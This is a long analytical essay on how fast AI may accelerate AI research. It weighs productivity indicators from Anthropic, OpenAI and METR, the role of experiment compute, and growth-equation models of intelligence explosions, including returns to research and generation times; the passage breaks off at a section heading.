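Companies can count output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged (added to the company's codebase) eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because the count ignores quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still considers the count quite informative. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic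 model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree, and it is a big assumption that the quality of the code has not fallen.

In September 2026 both companies published broader indicators. Anthropic proposed three: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The first is the source of the rise from 1% to 26%, between March and August, in the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision. If people did the remaining 74% in the same hours as before, with no help from AI, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times what people alone could do, which is far below 10×. But AI also helps with much of that 74%, so the true figure must be higher. Such a fast rise makes the measure worth watching, even if its exact meaning is unclear.

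OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI published its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the same day that its chief scientist called for an industry slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). By November, its agents were finishing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

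These counts don't measure the overall pace of progress. OpenAI warns that progress probably won't keep up with them, because research has many possible bottlenecks. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) identify human attention as one. By August, it had become the limit on what interactive agents at Anthropic could achieve. The agents were by then working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, which is useful work but would not have been necessary without them.

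The indicators all suggest that AI is speeding up AI research, but their estimates range from less than 2× to 12×. The evidence allows for Cotra's tenfold speed-up, but only the weakest of it supports a number that high.

### Whether extra chips for experiments explain part of it

Tadepalli suggests that METR's pace could be right even if researchers have not become ten times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models, but not in experiment compute, which researchers use to try out ideas beforehand. Cotra assumes in the derivation that experiment compute stayed on trend. If Anthropic gave its researchers far more of it, algorithmic progress could have sped up with much less help from AI.

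In Greenblatt's model, if experiment compute grew to twice its trend level and AI's help did not change, overall progress would rise to 1.24×. The exponents roughly reproduce that figure. Doubling compute makes algorithmic progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. If algorithms account for two-thirds of all progress, the total rises by two-thirds of 37%, or about 24%. This increase is a little over a quarter of the acceleration METR measured.

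Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had good reason to move more chips to its researchers. When researchers can write and test ideas faster, each additional chip they get produces more. It would be strange for Anthropic to leave its researchers waiting for chips if they had become several times as productive.

A second argument is based on what a large labour speed-up would imply. Tadepalli had earlier calculated that researchers working 7 times as fast would be enough to explain an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6×. Under the same model, a company with that labour speed-up should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its frontier AI. The 98% figure assumes that research speed rises with the square root of headcount, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times the staff. The 91% figure comes from the model's exponents, which make the same speed-up worth about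 11 times the compute. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind in a November survey, part of its update on research acceleration. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Those answers imply that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which in the model makes overall progress at most 1.12 times as fast.

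The 1.3× estimate is probably too low for Anthropic. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and was already a capable coding model, so the comparison leaves out the speed-up researchers had gained by then. The survey also covers a different company, and people may be no better at estimating the effect of losing 40% of their colleagues than at judging their own speed. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher, though not by much.

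Google DeepMind's progress is some further evidence that AI labour is not yet decisive in AI research. Its newest Gemini models have caught up with the frontier on public benchmarks, even though Tadepalli reads its published results on research automation as closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI labour were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen behind. However, Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still trail in the models it has not released.

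In the follow-up *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes that Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to AI's help and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A likely reason is that, when both inputs grow by the same multiple, the exponents give labour 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. At that share, the AI-driven pace is 1 + 0.44 × 0.9, or about 1.4×. Researchers also need a smaller speed-up if compute grows with labour. To make algorithms advance three times as fast, labour and compute would each have to be three times their trend, whereas labour alone would have to be 7.4 times its trend.

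If Anthropic bought or moved those chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused that part of the acceleration too. The chips' contribution still matters separately for a forecast, because a company can shift only so many chips to experiments before it has to wait for more. The more the chips contributed, the less reason there is to expect the acceleration to feed itself.

METR's published evidence doesn't settle the question. METR may have had good grounds for discounting experiment compute, since it had seen data on training compute in each domain and on algorithmic progress when it made its 80% guess, but Anthropic redacted the material that would show whether it did. The check that Anthropic cancelled would not have helped much, because it concerned the split between capabilities and safety. It would be more useful to know how quickly Anthropic's experiment compute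 grew before and after October 2025. Anthropic already lists compute allocation among the things the public ought to know, so it could reasonably publish those growth rates.

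## Calculating the time left when each doubling comes sooner

How long a company will take to go much faster depends on how much sooner each improvement in AI brings the next one, which its present pace does not show. The simplest case to calculate is a fully automated loop, in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Later steps of the estimate have to account for several obstacles that this case leaves out.

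### Solomonoff's example

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen once machines did the work of improving computers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells the idea in its simplest form. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the job of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

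**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years**

The sum never passes four years, no matter how many terms one adds. The first doubling takes half of that time. After five doublings, the computers are 32 times as fast and about six and a half weeks remain.

In Solomonoff's own version, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the price of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and every two years once the artificial researchers match the human computer science community. The result also depends on how much is spent on machines each year. If the yearly budget would buy machines equal to a tenth of that community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, they take about 21 years. The wait less than doubles because the machines soon do most of the research that makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff expected the 11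 years to begin around 2025.

In both versions, researchers who work twice as fast always achieve twice as much. Real research gets harder as it goes on, so the calculation has to allow for that.

### The growth equation

Most recent calculations start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

**dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given chip can do, and dA/dt is how fast A improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is.

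The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If the workforce stays the same, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, a team that took one year to double efficiency would need two years to double it again.

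At full automation, the number of researchers depends on the software. If C is the fixed stock of chips, the workforce is C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives the equation for the automated loop:

**dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β**

The constant k combines the number of chips with the productivity of the researchers (it equals δ × C^λ).

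Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, which means p is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) bases its analysis on the same balance between feedback and diminishing returns.

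The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is 1.5, a company would need 59% more researchers to keep the growth rate steady while efficiency doubles. But doubling efficiency gives it 100% more, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, the break-even point, the extra researchers would only make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Notation differs between papers. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here. If λ is 1 and β is two-thirds, then r is 1.5 in this notation and 1.33 in his. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the condition for an explosion as a sum instead of a ratio. In the simplest case it is φ + λ > 1, where φ (phi) is 1 − β. The break-even point is the same in all three versions, but using a value from one in another will give the wrong number of months.

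The most doubtful step is probably treating efficiency as extra researchers. Tadepalli points out that, in this kind of model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, but the model could also underestimate progress, since AI systems can work on becoming more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. Ord therefore sees the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, and says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for what it describes.

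### The finite end time

Let g be the growth rate of efficiency at the start, and let m be the pace as a multiple of g, so that m starts at 1. The end time follows in three steps:

- Efficiency grows at the rate g × m.
- Each 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace by about (λ − β)%, so the pace itself grows at the rate (λ − β) × g × m.
- Because the pace grows at a rate proportional to itself, its reciprocal, 1/m, falls in a straight line, losing (λ − β) × g every year.

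The reciprocal starts at 1, so it reaches zero after a time of

**T = 1 / ((λ − β)g)**

The time left before the pace becomes infinite is T/m, where T is the total time from the start and m is the current pace as a multiple of the starting pace. Half of T is left when the pace reaches 2×, a quarter at 4×, and a tenth at 10×. In Solomonoff's example, where λ is 1 and β is 0, T is four years, so the first doubling of the pace takes two years.

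The time left does not depend on how the loop reached its present pace. A company that climbs slowly to 4× has as much time left as one that jumps there overnight, if λ and β are the same. The rule also applies when the pace falls. If λ is 1, taking away half the chips that run the automated researchers halves the pace and doubles the time left.

Small errors in measuring the pace cause large errors in the estimated time left. If someone measured a fully automated loop no more precisely than METR measured Anthropic (1.3× to 3×), and T was 33 months, the time left could be from 11 to 25 months.

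Even perfect measurements would leave some uncertainty, because discoveries arrive at unpredictable times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smooth growth in the equation with separate improvements that arrive at random. In one of its examples, each improvement doubles efficiency and the first takes 4.5 months on average. The mean time to the end is 19 months, but the middle 90% of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months.

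Waiting doesn't reduce the forecast's relative uncertainty. When the expected doubling time has fallen to one month, the mean time left is 4.2 months and the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months, so the longest plausible wait is still more than three times the shortest. The range would be narrower if progress came in many small steps, and wider if λ and β were unknown, as they are in reality.

### A worked example

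Suppose that λ is 1 and that efficiency triples every year at the starting pace. Tripling is a reasonable round number. Tadepalli cites one estimate that the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls 3.2-fold a year, and another that the computation needed to train one halves every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year.

Growth that compounds continuously and triples a quantity in a year has a rate of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). With r at 1.5, the calculation is:

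- β = 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67, so λ − β = 0.33
- T = 1 ÷ (0.33 × 1.10) = 2.7 years, or about 33 months
- time left at a pace of 2×: 33 ÷ 2 = 16.4 months
- time left at a pace of 10×: 33 ÷ 10 = 3.3 months
- time from 2× to 10×: 16.4 − 3.3 = 13.1 months

Two other values of r give these results:

| r | λ − β | From 1× to the end time | From 2× to 10× | Growth in efficiency between 2× and 10× | From 2× to 10× if the starting pace is eight times higher |
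|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 66 months | 26 months | 15,600-fold | 14 weeks |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 33 months | 13 months | 125-fold | 7 weeks |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 23 months | 9 months | 30-fold | 5 weeks |

Some published estimates of r are below 1, in which case the loop slows down and has no end time.

The table assumes that AI does all the research, and 2× in it means that efficiency is growing ninefold a year instead of threefold. Anthropic's present pace of about 2× covers more than software, and people still do much of the research, so a gain in efficiency does not raise research effort in proportion. The table therefore cannot be used to calculate the time left from Anthropic's present pace.

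The last column allows for a sudden jump in the pace of progress. A company that reaches full automation might run far more artificial researchers than it ever had human ones, and its pace could jump before any feedback occurred. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats this initial speed-up as a separate input. The eightfold figure is only an illustration. It multiplies g by eight and so divides every time by eight.

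In that column, 2× and 10× are multiples of the new starting pace, so they correspond to 16× and 80× the old one. If the end point were instead 10× the old pace, there would be even less time, because the jump alone would take the company to 8×. The rest would take about seven weeks with r at 1.2, three and a half weeks at 1.5, and two and a half weeks at 1.9. The size of the jump can therefore matter more than r, which changes the time by a factor of less than three across the table.

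### How the other inputs change the answer

The starting growth rate matters as much as any other input, since doubling g halves all the times in the table. The estimate of 3.2-fold a year has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. With r at 1.5, that range alone means the time from 2× to 10× could be anywhere from under 8 months to 33 months.

Chan and colleagues start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, near the fast end of that range. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, and find that the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. They get this figure by adding the lengths of nine doublings, each shorter than the last.

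Using the formula with the same inputs, Li and colleagues calculate an end time of 16.65 months, which puts a tenfold pace at 15 months. The two-month difference from Chan and colleagues' result is small compared with the other uncertainties. It arises because Chan and colleagues let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months, while in the formula the pace starts rising immediately, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months.

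The λ value of 1.40 is a more serious problem. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated effort. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.39, the value implied by Chan and colleagues' figures, the end time moves from 17 months to 23.

Better estimates of r would not settle this, because the end time depends on the difference between λ and β, and r is only their ratio. If research effort and efficiency have each been growing steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, so it can be estimated from past growth rates without knowing λ. But r is 1.5 whether λ is 1 and β is 0.67, or λ is 0.5 and β is 0.33. Going from 2× to 10× takes 13 months with the first pair and 26 with the second, so a forecast needs to give λ as well as r.

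### Why infinity is not a prediction

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has now passed, and the prediction was wrong.

Ord is not sure that anyone working on intelligence explosions believes progress would actually become infinite. An equation can describe the early part of a process well and fail later, as exponential growth does for a population that eventually runs out of food. Software efficiency must have some upper limit, and the time each round of improvement takes may stop the pace from rising long before that. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and that hardware speed is limited. Solomonoff had already warned that infinities usually show where equations stop being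 valid, though he still thought at least hundredfold growth was very likely.

Some measures can reach an infinite value harmlessly. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. That time is infinite if the system becomes perfectly reliable at some task, even if it is no good at anything else.

The infinite pace that the equation predicts at time T has little effect on the warning time, as long as the equation holds up to the chosen end point. The pace reaches 10× after 90% of T and 100× after 99%. If T is 33 months, going from 100× to infinity takes about ten days. If progress levelled off at 100×, the time from 2× to 10× would be almost the same.

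The pace would level off before reaching 10× if software could not become efficient enough, which is more likely when r is low. The table shows that taking the pace from 2× to 10× requires software to become 30 times as efficient with r at 1.9, and about 15,600 times as efficient with r at 1.2. For comparison, Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, most of it from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of computing. The slowest row of the table requires more than twice that gain in 26 months, with no new chips, and nobody knows whether software can still improve that much.

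Whether the equation gives a finite end time also depends on its exact form. Ord shows that progress can keep accelerating without becoming infinite at a finite time, for example if dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A) rather than a power of A. He thinks this could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. Every doubling of the pace would then take the same time, whereas under the power law each takes half as long as the last. The pace could also rise by the same amount each year, as it would if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30%.

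Suppose an observer has seen the pace of a fully automated loop rise from 1× to 2× in exactly one year. All three patterns fit, but they give very different forecasts:

| Pattern | Time from 2× to 4× | Time from 2× to 10× |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, with a finite end time | 6 months | 10 months |
| Pace doubles in equal times | 12 months | 28 months |
| Pace rises by equal amounts | 24 months | 8 years |

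An observer therefore cannot tell from a single doubling of the pace whether the 1/m rule applies. Timing the next doubling would help, although noisy measurements could still hide the difference. In the fastest case, the observer would know after six months, less than four months before the pace reached 10×.

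## When returns to research are close to break-even

Growth patterns are hardest to tell apart when r is close to 1. A weak feedback loop leaves the most time before progress runs away, but it changes the pace so slowly that an observer could watch for years without knowing whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. If λ is 1 and efficiency starts out tripling every year, the end time is 33 months away when r is 1.5, 10 years away when r is 1.1 and 19 years away when r is 1.05. There is no end time if r is 1 or less. Small errors in r matter so much here because the end time is inversely proportional to the gap between λ and β, which shrinks to zero as r approaches 1.

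### Two loops on either side of 1

Imagine two fully automated loops that start at the same pace, one with r at 1.05 and the other with r at 0.95. Every doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β):

- r = 1.05: β = 0.952, so each doubling multiplies the pace by 1.034
- r = 0.95: β = 1.053, so each doubling multiplies the pace by 0.964

After five doublings, which take roughly three years, software in both loops is 32 times as efficient. One loop is then running at 1.18 times its starting pace and the other at 0.83 times, so the first is only 1.4 times as fast as the second. When METR measured Anthropic, it would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3× to 3×, and the top of that range is 2.3 times the bottom. The faster loop would take about seven years to become 2.3 times as fast as the slower one.

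Mistaking one loop for the other would do little harm in those years, because neither loop's pace changes much. The faster loop might never run away in practice, because its software would have to become two million times as efficient to reach a pace of 2×, and it could run out of possible improvements long before that.

The long window depends on a slow start, though. If full automation made the pace jump to eight times its old level, everything afterwards would happen eight times as fast. The pace would pass 10× in less than six months with r at 1.05, but would sink to about 5.5× after a year with r at 0.95. An observer with METR's precision would need about 11 months to tell the two cases apart, which is five months too late if the end point is 10×.

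Progress can be very fast even when the feedback loop is slowing down. In one example from Eth and Davidson, r (the returns to research) is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Eth and Davidson suggest that people could keep r this close to 1, so such a value need not be a coincidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which kept the reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) near 1 for long periods in many countries. People might likewise hold AI research back when it seemed too fast and encourage it when it seemed too slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, to mark the point where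 a small improvement in AI adds more to future research than the growing difficulty of the work takes away.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers estimate r from past growth in software efficiency and human research effort, because no fully automated loop exists yet in which to measure it.

Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson consider this estimate the most relevant of those they collected. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning.

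The same method gave an r of 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 0.8 for computer chess. The chess estimate rests on unusually good data, because researchers can track chess programs' ratings over time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls such frequent data on software "the exception rather than the rule." But the chess programs in the study did not use deep learning, so their low r may not apply to today's AI.

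Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upwards because measures of training efficiency leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run and don't fully capture new abilities. They think each omission could mean that r is up to twice as high, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a shortage of chips for experiments. They put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%. The adjustments are rough guesses, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

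Ho and Whitfill (2025) give newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They also counted papers, and their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values well below 1.

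Ho and Whitfill acknowledge how weak their data are. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to computer vision. For the results of the research, they had only an average rate of improvement in each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. But reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, might have sped it up.

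Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to forecast that the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. With their λ of 1.40 and their starting pace, the full interval for language models gives times from six months to more than five years. In the other two fields, the lower parts of the intervals imply that the pace would never rise.

Chan and colleagues also warn that estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates would be too low if smarter AI added more to research than the model's count of researchers allows for.

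### An estimate from a company's own growth

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with a second method that avoids counting papers. At OpenAI, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly two-thirds of research spending. With that weighting, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3.2, or about 0.95.

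The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, which is itself in dispute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several published estimates. Combining them with the same growth in effort gives very different values of r:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training on text, for the largest models | 0.80 |
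| 3-fold | Initial training on text | 0.95 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.09 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.00 |

The difference between a 3-fold and a 3.5-fold gain is enough to raise r above 1. All four values also assume that the supply of chips for experiments keeps growing along with everything else. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the supply were fixed, the effective r could be a third as high, which would put all their central estimates below 1.

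### Acceleration that does not last

Nobody can calculate r precisely, and a speed-up in progress would not by itself show that r is above 1. Gradual automation speeds up progress for a while even when r is below 1, because AI adds to the research workforce in two ways. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and AI takes over tasks that people used to do. The second source of growth ends when there are no tasks left to take over.

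Suppose that each doubling of efficiency requires 2.5 times as much work as the one before. In a fully automated loop, the workforce would only double each time, so progress would slow down (r is about 0.76). While AI is still taking over tasks, however, suppose that the effective workforce quadruples with each doubling, half of that growth coming from efficiency and half from automation. Automation is complete by the start of the fourth doubling:

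| Doubling of efficiency | Work needed | Effective workforce | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 2nd | 25 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 3rd | 63 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 4th | 156 | 64 | 2.4 |
| 5th | 391 | 128 | 3.1 |
| 6th | 977 | 256 | 3.8 |
| 7th | 2,441 | 512 | 4.8 |

Progress starts to slow with the fifth doubling, and r is below 1 the whole time. But after almost two years, an observer would have seen four doublings, each much faster than the last, and might well conclude that an explosion had begun.

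Ord thinks real progress could follow a similar course. The growth rate would climb while AI took over the research, stay high for a time, and then fall as software approached its limits. Anthropic's recent speed-up fits the early part of this pattern, since AI is still taking over more of the company's research. The speed-up is therefore only weak evidence that the loop could sustain itself once automation was complete.

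Cunningham and colleagues describe another kind of temporary acceleration, which they call a growth spurt. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient.

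Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human researchers kept making gains as they spent more. This was one optimization task, and the agents' curve came from a single run, so newer models or another task might give a different result.

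### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition applies before full automation as well as after it, which makes it more useful than r for judging the present. It multiplies three quantities:

**returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

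Each "response" is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If AI did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers, the two responses would multiply to 1 and the condition would be the familiar r > 1. When people still do much of the work, better AI adds less to the research effort, so the loop needs higher returns to sustain itself.

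Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last quantity at 6.5. The response of research effort must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be self-sustaining at Anthropic if switching to Opus 4.8 made research there that much more productive.

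The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, or about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the condition would have required more than a ninefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and labour is only one of the inputs to research.

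But the 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The comparison also depends on the returns to research. If r is 1.2 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 13%. If r is 1.9, as in Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold is 8%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. It seems unlikely that the threshold has really been passed, since both the 1.9 and the fourfold gain may well be too high, but the estimate is close enough to the threshold that a small change in either could reverse the conclusion.

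In a METR note (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calculation "very loose." They are least certain about how better AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite their work and judge that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

### Ord's limit on what past returns can show

Ord argues that even a perfect measurement of returns so far would not show whether growth will explode. The time until growth becomes infinite is the sum of the times taken by an endless series of efficiency gains. The gains measured so far took a finite amount of time, whatever the returns were, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on the gains still to come. Returns could later rise sharply or collapse, whatever their level now.

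Ruling this out requires a strong assumption about how returns will change, such as that r stays constant. Ord still counts measured returns above break-even as some evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as some evidence against one. He also recommends checking whether returns are rising or falling, and how much faster each round of improvement could become.

A forecast for a finite end point, such as a pace of 10×, has the same problem. Returns measured while the pace rises from 1× to 2× may not hold from 2× to 10×, especially since r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

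### Experiments that would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would come from company disclosures rather than an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much computing power they have used to train each model since 2024, which would give a better estimate of how fast algorithms are improving. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies has data on the last of these, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than older estimates assume but progress is not, r is lower than it looks.

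Several experiments would help with what remains:

- **Vary the computing power.** Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labour too, and suggest using AI labour to keep the cost down. A still cheaper version is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
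- **Test small discoveries at large scale.** If algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, researchers can make progress with fewer chips. A full test needs as much computing power as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.
- **Separate data from algorithms.** Researchers could train models with different combinations of old and new data and algorithms. If most past progress came from better data, an explosion driven by software alone would be less likely, unless AI could also produce the data.
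- **Measure the value of a better model.** Giving some researchers a newer model and others an older one, at random, would show how much each extra point of capability adds to their work.

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that such experiments were feasible and thought it would be better to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples. Those studies would help predict when full automation might arrive, but not how the pace of progress would change afterwards.

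The experiments are unlikely to distinguish an r of 1.05 from one of 0.95, because that would require knowing the growth of both efficiency and effort to within a few percent. They have a better chance of ruling out an r of 2, at which the pace of a fully automated loop would rise from 2× to 10× in about nine months.

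## Allowing for the time each round of improvement takes

Even an exact value of r would not give the right number of months, because in the growth equation, every gain in efficiency helps research immediately. In practice, a better training method improves the research workforce only after a company has trained a model with it and put that model to work, which can take months. This delay slows the acceleration and limits how often anyone can check for it.

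### What smooth equations leave out

Ord illustrates the problem with the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are usually too short to hear, and a smooth curve describes the rising volume well enough. In AI research, the steps can last months or years, so a smooth curve may be a poor description.

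Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long each step takes, from a given AI system to the improved system that then does the research. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The pace of progress is the size of each step divided by its generation time. A smooth equation gives only the pace, so it cannot show whether progress sped up because the steps got bigger or because they took less time.

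Doubling time has the same drawback. It equals the generation time divided by the number of doublings in a round, so a four-month round that doubles efficiency has the same doubling time as an eight-month round that quadruples it. Suppose every round at a company takes four months, and three successive rounds improve efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold. The doubling time falls from four months to two and then to one, but the company still gets a new system only every four months.

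### When growth can become infinite

Ord's theorem, published in August 2026, says when a loop made of separate rounds can reach a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens if both of the following are true, and otherwise it does not:

- the generation times shrink so fast that an endless series of them adds up to a finite total
- capability keeps growing without bound from round to round

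If only finitely many rounds of improvement fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, capability on that date is finite. If infinitely many rounds fit, and they eventually raise capability past every level, this happens before that date.

Even if each round of improvement is shorter than the last, the total time can still grow without limit. Suppose the first round takes four months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. The total grows slowly but eventually passes any limit: the 100th round ends after about 21 months and the 1,000th after about 30. If the second round instead takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth, and so on with the square of the round's number, all the rounds together take 6.6 months. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with noticing this difference in a model of computers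 that speed up their own development.

Larger capability gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the length of round n is proportional to 1/n, capability, A, never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. If the length is proportional to 1/n^1.01, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the growth equation, so that the size of the workforce depends on the software from some months earlier. With any fixed delay, however short, growth no longer becomes infinite within a finite time, though it can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues, the total number of efficiency doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a company that had made 20 doublings would have made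 40 about six months later.

The theorem therefore makes infinite growth less likely without making fast growth much less likely. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers as infinite growth.

### How long the rounds are

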